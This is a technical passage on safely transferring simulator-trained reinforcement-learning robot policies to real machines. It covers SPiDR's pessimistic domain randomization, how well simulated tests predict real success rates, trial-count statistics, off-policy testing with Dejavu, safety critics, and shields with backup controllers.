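Limiting the average cost over all the simulators, the obvious way to add a cost limit to domain randomization, can still allow a high cost on the real system. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy has a cost of 10 in nine simulators and 150 in the tenth. Its average cost is 24, so it meets the limit, but if the real system resembles the tenth simulator, the real cost will be about six times the limit.

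Requiring the policy to pass in every simulator would fix that case, but not one that As and colleagues construct, in which all the simulators are slightly too optimistic. In terms of the widget arm, suppose a grip can either catch the part in a way that lets the arm work but scrapes the fixture, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or drop it, with no reward or cost from then on. The probabilities of catching the part are:

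| Grip | In every simulator | On the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Slow | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, endless scraping has a total cost of 99, so the quick grip's simulated cost is 0.51 × 99 = 50.49. If the cost limit is also 50.49, the quick grip just meets it, and training selects it because it earns more reward than the slow grip. Its real cost is 51.48, which is over the limit, while the slow grip would have been safe. The violation is small here because the error is only 0.01. With an error of 0.25, the largest the example allows, the real cost is 99 and the limit is 74.25.

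Wider ranges don't reliably help. As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car and tested them in a more detailed simulation that included tire forces, which the training simulators lacked. They widened the range of the throttle setting in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policies broke the cost limit at every width.

### SPiDR: charging the policy for uncertainty

As and colleagues designed SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", to avoid these violations without a worst-case search. It starts from a bound on the real cost of a policy:

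real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1−γ) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations that arise when the policy runs in simulation. L is the most that the future cost can change per unit of change in the state. A prediction error of size W therefore changes the future cost by at most L × W, and adding up these changes over a discounted episode gives the factor γ/(1−γ).

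For example, let γ be 0.99, let the future cost change by at most 2 for each meter of displacement, and let the simulators be wrong by 1 cm per step on average. The second term is 99 × 2 × 0.01, or about 2. A policy with a simulated cost of 20 then has a real cost of at most 22.

Nobody knows L or W before the policy runs on the real system, so SPiDR substitutes something that a computer can measure in simulation. At each step, one simulator carries the episode forward, while several others predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR calculates the variance of their predictions for each part of the state, such as position and speed, and adds these variances to get the disagreement v. Training then uses a higher cost:

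training cost = ordinary cost + λv

where λ is a number that the engineer chooses.

Suppose four simulators predict that a car turning hard will be at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 m, with speeds of 2.6, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.4 m/s. The variances are 0.005 and 0.08, so v = 0.085. With λ = 10, the step costs 0.85 even if the car hits nothing, and 30 such steps use up a cost limit of 25. If the car turns gently and the predictions are only a tenth as far apart, v is a hundredth as large and the step costs 0.0085. (Adding a variance in position to one in speed makes v depend on the units, so λ has to compensate for that as well.)

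The policy can still take uncertain actions when the reward is high enough, but not often. This is better targeted than lowering the cost limit in training, which demands the same extra caution everywhere. In a simulated pole-balancing task, As and colleagues found that the disagreement was greatest when the pole was nearly upright and the motor command was strong. A small error matters a lot there because the pole can fall either way.

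If the penalty is always at least as large as the true error term, any policy that meets the limit with the penalty included also meets it on the real system. The rest of the training is ordinary domain randomization, and any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can be used.

### The race car and the four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a real remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with ten trials per policy. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and harder collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each time step when any joint was near the end of its range, where its legs can strike each other.

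Both domain randomization and SPiDR met the cost limits in simulation. On both real machines, SPiDR still met them, while domain randomization exceeded them by a wide margin. There were too few trials to establish how often SPiDR would fail.

SPiDR's caution reduced reward surprisingly little. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost similar amounts of reward in the move from simulation to reality. On the car, SPiDR achieved a higher reward because the less cautious policies trained with domain randomization tended to overshoot the goal. Lowering the cost limit during training didn't make the car safe, even when the limit was zero, which the algorithm failed to reach.

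As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method that makes pessimistic estimates of future reward and cost. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR never fell. The comparison isn't quite fair, since RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, and As and colleagues suggest that it might do better with domain randomization. In four simulated tasks from a standard benchmark, the two methods performed about equally well.

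SPiDR doesn't need many simulators to measure disagreement. As and colleagues tried between one and 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks. With eight or more, the cost stayed within the limit every time, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. The figure of eight comes from experiments on those tasks, and the right number could well be different elsewhere.

### When all the simulators are wrong together

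The guarantee depends on the penalty being larger than the true error, but the penalty measures only how much the simulators differ from one another. As and colleagues prove a link between the two. With high probability,

true error ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where n is the number of simulators that make predictions and the C's don't depend on v. The last two terms shrink as n grows. The term with ε doesn't. It reflects how far the real system's behavior lies from the blend of all the simulators, and it stays the same however many of them the team runs. If the real system can do something to which every simulator gives zero probability, no finite ε is large enough and the guarantee fails.

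The wet patch shows how this happens. If each slide of the block is one step and friction varies between 0.39 and 0.41 across the simulators, they predict stopping distances between 1.12 and 1.18 m for a push at 3 m/s, with a variance of about 0.0003. But the block reaches the patch and travels 2.8 m. For a push at 2 m/s, which never reaches the patch, the simulators are nearly right and the variance is about a fifth as large. A λ big enough to cover the 1.65 m error in the fast push would also penalize the slow push a fifth as much, even though its prediction has almost no error. An engineer who doesn't know about the patch has no reason to choose such a large λ.

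Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested how well disagreement among learned models tracks their physical errors, using a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three networks to predict what the camera would see next. When they then made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its previous level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, less often than its 5% false alarm rate under normal conditions. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

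According to Khan and Šiljak, the failure occurred because the networks relied on the speed of the robot's own pusher, which they received as an input, and ignored how the block responded to being pushed. A change in friction shows up in the block's response. All three networks ignored it, so Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied set of networks wouldn't help unless its members also learned to use that response.

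SPiDR's simulators differ in physical settings that an engineer chose, rather than being copies of one network trained on the same data. If friction is one of those settings, their predictions will differ when friction affects the outcome. This makes SPiDR less prone to the problem than Khan and Šiljak's networks, but it only protects against errors related to the settings the engineer chose.

A penalty for one source of uncertainty sometimes protects against another. In the simulated race-car test with the missing tire forces, SPiDR was the only method that met the cost limit. This is probably because simulators with different throttle settings disagree most when the car drives fast, which is also when tire forces matter most, so the penalty for disagreement slowed the car down. An engineer can't count on this overlap. With the wet patch, the penalty doesn't protect against the error until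 it is high enough to slow down every push.

### Choosing λ, and what the caution costs

The theory requires a sufficiently large λ but gives no way to calculate it from simulated data. As and colleagues first choose a range of values that make the typical penalty about as large as the highest ordinary cost of a step, which is usually 1. They then run the policy trained with the largest λ on the real system and move to smaller values until the real cost is close to the limit. On the race car they tried values between 45 and 65, and 45 kept the car within the limit and performing well.

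The first policy to run on the real system is zero-shot, but the final one isn't, because real trials helped to choose it. The procedure approaches the limit from the safe side, with a new policy at each step, but it doesn't guarantee that the next policy will stay within the limit. A team that can't accept that risk has to keep the first value and the performance it gives.

Tangri and Calliess followed the same procedure on three simulated benchmarks and, after testing, lowered λ from the recommended starting values of 7, 0.66 and 120 to 0.1, 0.1 and 5. With λ at 120, no policy could meet the penalized limit even in simulation, so training would only have reduced the cost, without optimizing the reward. With the tuned values, SPiDR was safe on all three benchmarks but earned less reward than Dejavu, their own method, which checks each new policy against real data before using it.

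Han and Feng compared several methods in two simulated tasks, navigating a robot around hazards and driving a car in traffic. The physics in both tasks differed from the physics in training.

| Training method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
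| Robust to disturbed sensor readings | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

In the navigation task, SPiDR earned about half as much reward as domain randomization and still slightly exceeded the cost limit. Han and Feng observed that the robot trained with SPiDR sometimes stopped, which is safe but doesn't complete the task. Domain randomization had a higher cost there than training in one simulator, so variety alone can make a policy less safe. The driving rewards varied so much between runs that their ranking means little, but the costs show the same advantage for the two cautious methods. The robust method in this comparison was designed to withstand sensor errors, so its poor results aren't evidence against robust training over different physics.

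In Han and Feng's own method, a network summarizes recent experience into a short description of the environment, which the policy uses to choose its actions. The description is unreliable at first, so the policy cautiously judges each action by the worst part of its predicted range of costs. As more data come in, it gradually shifts toward judging by the average. When Han and Feng removed the early caution, the cost started above the limit and came down only as the robot learned which environment it was in.

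This lets the policy be cautious only early in deployment. But Han and Feng assume that the real environment lies within the range of the training simulators. If it doesn't, the policy may become less cautious as its description of the environment appears to become more reliable, even though it can't describe the real environment.

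## Testing a simulator-trained policy before it acts on the real system

Cautious training makes a policy less likely to exceed its cost limit, but the team still has to decide whether to release the policy it trained. The easiest way to gather evidence is to run the policy in a simulator and count failures. These tests are fairly good at identifying the better of two policies but much worse at predicting how often either will fail on the real system, which the team needs to know to judge whether a policy will stay within its cost limit.

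### What simulated tests predict

For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a digital twin of a cheap 3D-printed robot arm and ran each of five policies on the same 45 arrangements of household objects, both in the twin and on the real arm. None of the policies had trained on data from the real setup.

| Policy | Success in the twin | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes code and uses Galaxea 0.5 to grasp | 84% | 64% |
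| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The twin ranked all five policies correctly, but it overstated every success rate, by 9 to 31 points. Hickok attributes much of the trouble on one task to a plastic bin that weighs far less than its simulated copy, so the real arm easily knocks it out of place. The perfect ranking is also partly luck, since the test covered only five policies in one room. The top two policies differed by five real successes out of 45, a gap that chance could easily produce.

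Other studies have found that simulators can rank policies well but get their success rates wrong. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. The simulator ranked the policies correctly in eight, but its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average.

Researchers usually summarize agreement between simulated and real success rates with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line. Because r ignores any constant shift or change of scale, it can be high even when the simulated rates are far from the real ones. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that generates simulated scenes, has an overall r of 0.91. On its dish-stacking task, r is 0.88, yet two policies that succeeded in every real attempt succeeded in only 34% and 64% of simulated ones, and a third succeeded in 40% of real attempts but no simulated ones.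 This simulator underestimated success rates while Hickok's overestimated them, so a team can't apply a standard correction.

World models give the highest correlations with results from real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) reached 0.989 across eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 across six. In the second study, the world model received only the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to the model's mistakes. Hickok also cites work showing that released world models often predict success for attempts that actually failed.

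Simulators have looked less accurate in tests by people who didn't build them. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ran five policies through 11,800 attempts in three existing simulators and 1,115 on real robots. The rank correlation between simulated and real results, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. Fine-tuning the policies briefly on data from the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.875. Each policy got only five real attempts per task and condition, so noise in the real results probably explains some of the disagreement.

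The simulator that scored 0.40 was SIMPLER, whose creators had reported a strong correlation on their own tasks. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also tested it on five policies and got a result equivalent to ordering eight of the ten pairs correctly. The survey *Physical AI* concludes that a team has to recheck how well the simulator agrees with the real system whenever the policies or conditions change.

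Agreement tends to be worse when small physical details decide the outcome. In *X2Real* (2026), r was 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.74 once the researchers included three precision tasks. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, 40 of one policy's 44 failures on five container tasks involved the false contacts described earlier, and the benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. Careful modeling improves agreement. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), Hickok reports an r of 0.90 for a carefully authored reconstruction and 0.51 for a default reconstruction of the same setup.

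Most of this evidence measures whether a policy succeeds at its task, and a successful policy can still be unsafe. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks, covering events such as spills and collisions. Depending on the policy, 6% to 21% of successful attempts broke a rule. Some policies looked about 80% safe because they often did nothing, but they broke a rule in 30% to 54% of the attempts in which they touched an object. Results from a smaller comparison on a real robot arm only partly agreed with the simulation.

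Results may also be worse for reinforcement learning. Most policies in these studies learned by imitating demonstrations, so their training did not reward them for exploiting simulator errors. A policy that learned by trial and error may rely on those errors, and a test in the same simulator will count the resulting false successes as real. Singh's audit showed how misleading such a test can be. A team should therefore test in a simulator that was not used in training, preferably one with a different physics engine.

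### How many real trials it takes

Real trials avoid the simulator's errors, but a convincing test needs a lot of them. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n episodes without failing is

(1 − p)^n

To show with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 runs without a failure. A policy that fails 1% of the time would pass all n runs with probability 0.99^n, and 299 is the smallest n that brings this to 5% or less. If one run fails, the team needs 473 runs in total.

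After ten successful runs in a row, a policy's failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, because a policy that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). For a larger number of runs n, all successful, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

On Telrandhe and Sharma's home-built arm, 299 runs of 48 seconds would take about four hours, plus the time to reset the scene. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 runs, or 40 hours. This is practical when a failure means a dropped brick. But a policy that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, so on a dangerous system the test itself may cause an accident.

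### Combining simulated and real trials

A team can reduce the number of real trials by using them to correct simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, test a policy on many simulated cases and repeat a small random sample of the cases on the real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the repeated cases

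Suppose a policy scores 0.84 on average across 1,000 simulated cases. In 60 other cases, it averages 0.80 in simulation and 0.60 on the real robot. Adding the difference of −0.20 to 0.84 gives an estimated real-world score of 0.64. This is higher than the 0.60 from real trials alone because the lower simulated score on those 60 cases suggests they were slightly harder than usual. The method also computes a confidence interval, which is valid no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

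Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 objects tested both in simulation and on the real robot, and 700 tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Without simulation, the same precision would have required over 25% more real testing, which they describe as a saving of over 25% in hardware trials. The saving was over 20% in a second experiment and zero in a third.

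The difference came from the correlation between real and simulated scores, which was 0.72 in the first experiment, 0.59 in the second and −0.05 in the third. If the two scores vary by the same amount, the correction is less noisy than the real scores only when the correlation is above 0.5. Below that, using the simulator makes the estimate noisier. Running more simulations helps only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials.

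This correlation is across different cases for a single policy, whereas the figures near 0.98 are across the average scores of different policies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly but predict poorly which objects a given policy will drop. In Hickok's experiment, the twin and the real arm gave the same outcome for 56% to 91% of the arrangements, depending on the policy.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for fine-grained handling tasks. Needing a quarter fewer runs is useful, but the untested policy would still have to carry out about 224 instead of 299.

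### Judging a new policy from the old one's data

Often a safe *baseline policy* is already running on the real system, and a new *candidate policy* is proposed to replace it. *Off-policy evaluation* uses recordings of the baseline to estimate how the candidate would perform, without having to run the candidate.

Suppose the widget arm makes two moves per episode. The baseline chooses a fast move half the time, and the candidate would choose one 80% of the time. The baseline makes two fast moves in 25% of episodes, while the candidate would do so in 64%. Each recording with two fast moves should therefore count 0.64/0.25 = 2.56 times. The same number comes from multiplying the ratios for the two steps:

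(0.8/0.5) × (0.8/0.5) = 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56

A recording with two slow moves has a weight of (0.2/0.5)² = 0.16. If 1,000 baseline episodes include 25 collisions, all after two fast moves, the candidate would have about 25 × 2.56 = 64 collisions in the same number of episodes.

The calculation needs no model of the arm, because the chance that two fast moves lead to a collision is the same whichever policy chose them and so cancels out of the ratio. The remaining probabilities are known exactly, because each policy is a program that computes the probability of choosing each action. This is a big advantage over reusing data from last year's gripper, where the team has to estimate how the machine's behavior changed.

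The weights become extreme in longer episodes. A recording of ten fast moves has a weight of 1.6^10, or about 110, and one of 50 fast moves has a weight of about 16 billion. A typical 100-step episode with equal numbers of fast and slow moves has a weight of about 0.0000000002. In theory the average weight is still exactly 1, but only because of episodes so rare that the team will never record one.

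The average squared weight measures how much data this wastes. In the example, it grows by a factor of 1.36 at every step. After ten steps it is about 22, so 1,000 recordings are roughly as informative as 46 equally weighted ones. After 100 steps it is about 20 trillion, and no realistic amount of data is enough.

The remedy is to change the policy only slightly at a time. If the candidate chooses the fast move 51% of the time instead of 80%, the average squared weight is only 1.5 after 1,000 steps. The recordings are then nearly as useful as trials of the candidate itself. But the candidate is also nearly identical to the baseline, so a large improvement takes many small replacements, each with its own test.

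### Dejavu

A weighted average can be low by chance. *High-confidence policy improvement* (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore replaces the baseline only if a confidence bound computed from the weighted data meets a threshold. For a safety cost, the upper bound must be within the limit. The team has to fix the amount of data in advance, and the guarantee applies to each test separately. If 20 unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

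Tangri and Calliess designed Dejavu, published in November 2026, to keep a single guarantee over an unlimited series of replacements. It works as follows:

1. The baseline policy runs on the real system and records episodes.
2. The team trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline, with a penalty for departing from it. The team then freezes the candidate.
3. A computer calculates the candidate's weighted cost in each recorded episode.
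4. It computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost and updates the bound as more episodes arrive.
5. If the bound falls to the cost limit or below, the candidate becomes the new baseline, and recording starts again from nothing. If the test runs out of data first, the baseline stays in place, and the next candidate can use the same recordings.

The weighted cost of an episode is

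X = the sum over all steps t of γ^t × min(w_t, w_max) × c_t

where c_t is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor and w_t is the product of the probability ratios up to that step. The cap w_max keeps a few enormous weights from dominating. The test also adds a small allowance for costs after the last recorded step.

The bound comes from an imaginary betting game. Divide X by its largest possible value to get a number Y between 0 and 1. To test whether the true average of Y is as high as some value m, start with a capital of 1 and bet before each episode that Y will be lower than m:

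new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y))

Here λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is m or more, these bets don't make money on average. Ville's 1939 theorem then implies that the capital has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the true average is below m. With m = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each episode without cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, so 62 such episodes in a row are enough to reach 20.

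The theorem holds at every point in the game, so the team can check the result after each batch of episodes and stop as soon as the candidate policy passes. With an ordinary confidence interval, each extra check would give a bad policy another chance to pass by luck.

Dejavu splits a fixed error budget across an unlimited series of tests. The first baseline's tests get half of the budget, the second baseline's get a sixth, the third's get a twelfth, and so on, so the fractions never add up to more than 1. When a candidate passes, its test's share of the budget goes to the next baseline. This is valid because a safe promotion uses none of the permitted error, and after an unsafe one the guarantee has already failed.

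In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. If the method's assumptions hold, the chance that at least one deployed policy exceeds the cost limit is therefore at most 10%. The limit covers only the average cost.

### Why a bad simulator costs data instead of safety

The simulator is used to produce candidate policies but not to test them. If it is badly wrong, it produces candidates that are unsafe or barely safe, so more of them fail the test or need more recordings to pass.

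Tangri and Calliess show that the average number of episodes needed to approve a candidate is at least

2 × ln(1/α) × (B − d)/s

where α is the test's share of the error budget, B is the largest possible value of X, d is the cost limit and s is the *slack*, the amount by which the candidate's true cost is below the limit. In one of their benchmarks, d is 5, B is about 272 and α is about 0.019 for the first test. Even a candidate that never incurs any cost needs about 425 episodes of 1,000 steps. One with a true cost of 2.5 needs at least 850, and one with a true cost of 4 needs at least 2,100, which is twice what a single test may collect. If the costs vary a lot between episodes, the number grows with the square of 1/s instead.

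With a more accurate simulator, training can leave a reliable margin below the limit. A team with a poor simulator can get the same effect by setting a stricter limit in training, though the policy may earn less reward.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators in a similar way when the policy under test can run on the real system. The method uses simulators to set the size of each bet and real trials to determine whether it wins. The confidence interval shrinks faster with good simulators and is wider with bad ones, but it always remains valid. The method builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), which produced an estimate without an interval.

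### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks, with 20 training runs, each from a different random seed, on each one:

- In HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 3.21 meters per second.
- In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a target without entering any of 16 hazard zones.
- In IcyLake, a player crosses a grid of 16 tiles and pays for each visit to an icy one.

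The "production" systems, which stood in for reality, were also simulations. They differed from the training simulators in ways that made them too optimistic. For example, the two robots had motors 10% to 30% stronger than in training, and the PointGoal robot also responded to commands one step late.

Dejavu kept its safety guarantee on all three benchmarks. Of the three other methods compared, HCPI and SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, and HCPI hardly improved on the initial policy. CPO (constrained policy optimization), which learned directly on the production system, earned the most reward of all four but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

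These results are encouraging, but the comparisons weren't entirely fair. HCPI trained its candidates on a fifth of its production data instead of in a simulator, so its slow progress may reflect weak candidates as much as a strict test. SPiDR used no production data in the final runs, but the comparison didn't count the production trials used to tune its penalty. Twenty runs also can't confirm a 10% limit very precisely, since even 20 runs without a violation would leave a violation rate of up to 14% possible.

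Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million production steps on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8.7 million on PointGoal and 0.8 million on IcyLake. Collecting this much data is less of a burden if the baseline is doing useful work in the meantime. A factory arm that runs all day produces the recordings anyway, whereas a research robot would have to run just to collect them.

### What the guarantee depends on

The baseline has to vary its actions. If it never makes a fast move in some situation, its recordings don't show what a fast move would do there, and the ratio for that action would have a zero in the denominator. Many industrial controllers always give the same command in the same state, so a team would first have to add randomness and make sure the randomized controller is still safe. The candidate can then use only actions that the baseline sometimes takes.

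The proof also assumes that the weights never reach the cap. When one does, the calculation cuts it down and understates the candidate's cost, which could make an unsafe policy look safe. Tangri and Calliess check this assumption by averaging the capped weights, which should give 1. The average was 0.98 on IcyLake, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, so the assumption didn't strictly hold on any of them.

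For HalfCheetahVelocity, where the cost limit was 5, their formula would allow the true cost to be up to 20 higher than estimated if the same share of weight were missing at every step. The actual error was probably much smaller, because early steps lose the least weight and count the most after discounting. Separate measurements of the deployed policies also supported the safety claim, and they provide more of the evidence for safety on that benchmark than the theorem does.

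Another assumption is that episodes are independent and start from the same range of conditions. This is reasonable for an arm that returns to its starting pose after every widget, but not for a power grid, which never resets and where one bad hour affects the next. A thousand consecutive recordings from such a system may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

The real system's behavior must also stay the same. If the gripper wears down, a policy that passed last month may now exceed the limit. Tangri and Calliess leave both continuous operation and changing dynamics to future work. A team could discard old recordings and retest its baseline regularly, but the lifetime guarantee doesn't cover that procedure.

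Nobody may train or choose a candidate using data from the current baseline, because the candidate would then be tested on data that had helped to shape it. This condition is a particular problem for a digital twin in the strict sense, which is continually updated with those same data. A team could calibrate the twin only on recordings from earlier baselines, but the twin would then be slightly outdated. HCPI deals with the same problem by keeping separate recordings for training and testing.

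### Systems with no safe baseline

Dejavu can't be used to approve the first policy on a new machine. It assumes that this policy is safe by design or that the team has already verified its safety by running it on the real system. In the two robot benchmarks, this check took 256 episodes, during which no one yet knew whether the policy was safe.

A team can sometimes create a baseline. A simple hand-written controller that moves the widget arm slowly may be easy to prove safe, and small random variations in its speed would supply data for testing a slightly faster candidate. Each approved candidate could then become the baseline for the next. This process is slow, and it can't reach a policy that works in a completely different way, because the importance weights would become extremely large.

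Some systems can't be run slowly and safely at first. A drone has to produce enough lift from the first moment, and a controller for an unstable process can't begin by doing very little. The team then has to rely on simulated tests, preferably in several independent simulators, and on a large safety margin. It may also be able to test on a cheaper physical copy. Tangri and Calliess mention Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, a 2023 method that adds a more realistic intermediate environment and a learned safety shield. None of these tests can reliably quantify the risk of the first real run, so the real system needs protection that still works if the policy turns out to be unsafe.

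## Protecting the real system while the policy explores it

A policy that learns on the real system will sometimes choose a dangerous action, so the team needs a safeguard that stops the action before it does damage. The team can build the safeguard in simulation, but the safeguard may then inherit the simulator's errors. It can also block actions that the policy needs to learn from.

### Predicting failure with a safety critic

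A *safety critic* is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure later in the episode. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one in a setting where failures are harmless, such as a simulator. The robot practices an easier task there, and a program marks each failure, such as a fall. Training moves the critic's estimate for each state and action toward

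1 if the state is a failure, and otherwise γ × (the critic's estimate for the next state and action)

With γ = 0.9, an action that makes a fall certain in three steps gets an estimate of 0.9³, or 0.73. When the robot later learns the real task, the critic filters its actions at every step:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The computer discards those with an estimated risk above a limit, such as 0.05.
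3. The robot takes one of the remaining actions, usually one that the policy favors.
4. If no action is left, the robot takes the least risky one.

The critic has to estimate the risk of an action assuming that a careful policy acts afterward. If a random policy takes over instead, even a cautious step onto a bridge seems likely to end in failure. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it already filters the actions. They also make the robot choose actions just below the risk limit so that the critic learns where the boundary lies.

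The experiments covered three simulated tasks and counted failures during learning. On a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the learner fell in about 1% of attempts. A four-legged robot that had practiced at 0.3 m/s learned to run at 0.4 m/s and fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as without the safety critic. A robot hand dropped a cube less often with the critic than with any other method tested, but it ended up worse at turning the cube than a hand that learned without protection, because the critic was too cautious.

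A 5% fall rate is tolerable for a small walking robot but not for a machine that can injure someone. The method's safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exactly right and its training data cover every situation the robot will meet. It also assumes that every safe state offers an action leading to another safe state. A vehicle going too fast to stop before a wall has no such action, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

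### Shields and backup controllers

A *shield* is a program that checks each action and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones. The replacement often comes from a *backup controller*, which is designed only to keep the system safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the learned policy may act only if the backup controller could still recover the robot afterward. Otherwise the backup controller takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible. The paper's backup controller brings a running robot to a stop and then keeps it balanced. This rule can protect the robot indefinitely if the robot starts in a recoverable state and the prediction of what is recoverable is right.

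*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield before training begins. In one of its two small grid worlds, the floor is slippery and the player must avoid lava. The software calculates the lowest probability of ever reaching the lava, and the shield blocks actions according to an adjustable threshold. In the other world, the calculation assumes that an opponent always makes the worst possible move for the player, so the player doesn't have to get caught repeatedly to learn how to escape. These shields are accurate because the software generates its model from the game's own code, which a real robot doesn't have.

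Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, developed an earlier method for robots that navigate rooms by camera:

1. In the "Sim" stage, they train a task policy and a backup policy in many randomized rooms.
2. In the "Lab" stage, they continue training in rooms closer to the final ones. The backup policy takes over whenever a safety critic predicts that the robot will come too close to an obstacle.
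3. Before deployment, they calculate minimum rates of success and safety for new rooms of the same kind.

This critic predicts the robot's closest future distance to an obstacle, so it can learn from near misses as well as collisions. Hsu and colleagues object that critics like Srinivasan and colleagues' depend heavily on γ. With γ at 0.9, a collision that is certain in 20 steps gets a risk estimate of only 0.12, which would pass a limit of 0.2. In their tests, such critics often detected danger only when the robot was very close to an obstacle.

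In five Lab settings, Hsu and colleagues' method reduced safety violations during training by 77%, 4%, 76%, 62% and 23% compared with earlier methods. In new rooms after training, the reductions were 38%, 26%, 54%, 34% and 28%. The last figure in each list is for realistic room layouts, where the backup policy sometimes failed in tight spaces. The Lab stage was also a simulation, so none of the violations during training involved a physical robot.

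They then ran the finished policies on a real four-legged robot indoors. Their own policy reached the target in 77% of runs and avoided collisions in 87%, consistent with the calculated minimums of 70% for success and 71% for safety. A policy with the type of critic used by Srinivasan and colleagues achieved 67% on both measures, and one with no separate safety component achieved 43% on both. Their policy still collided in 13% of runs, which is too often for a home with small children.

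Requiring more clearance doesn't always help. In the realistic rooms, the success rate was 68% with the smallest clearance, 79% with a medium one and 76% with the largest. In one run with the largest clearance, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target, apparently because the space around it was too tight. This brought the robot close to a wall, and it couldn't get away.

### When the shield inherits the simulator's error

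Suppose a driverless vehicle is learning to make deliveries at 10 m/s, and a shield brakes when an obstacle is only one stopping distance away. By the formula for the sliding block, with constant braking a in place of μg, the stopping distance at speed v is

d = v²/(2a)

In the simulator, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s², so the shield starts braking 10 m before the obstacle. If the real brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 10), or about 4.5 m/s. The shield has worked as designed and would have passed every test in that simulator.

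To prevent this, the engineer needs a lower limit on the real braking. If it could be weaker than the simulated braking by a fraction e, the shield needs a margin of

d × e/(1 − e)

on top of the simulated distance d. Here e is 0.2, so the margin is a quarter of d, or 2.5 m. At 20 m/s it would be 10 m, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A shield that checks for obstacles ten times a second needs up to 1 m more at 10 m/s, because the vehicle can travel that far between checks.

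The margin makes the vehicle slower wherever its view is short. If it can see only 10 m ahead, it must be able to stop within 10 m. Braking at 5 m/s² would allow a speed of 10 m/s, but braking at 4 m/s² allows only √(2 × 4 × 10) = 8.9 m/s. The same trip takes 12% longer, even on days when the brakes work as well as they do in the simulator.

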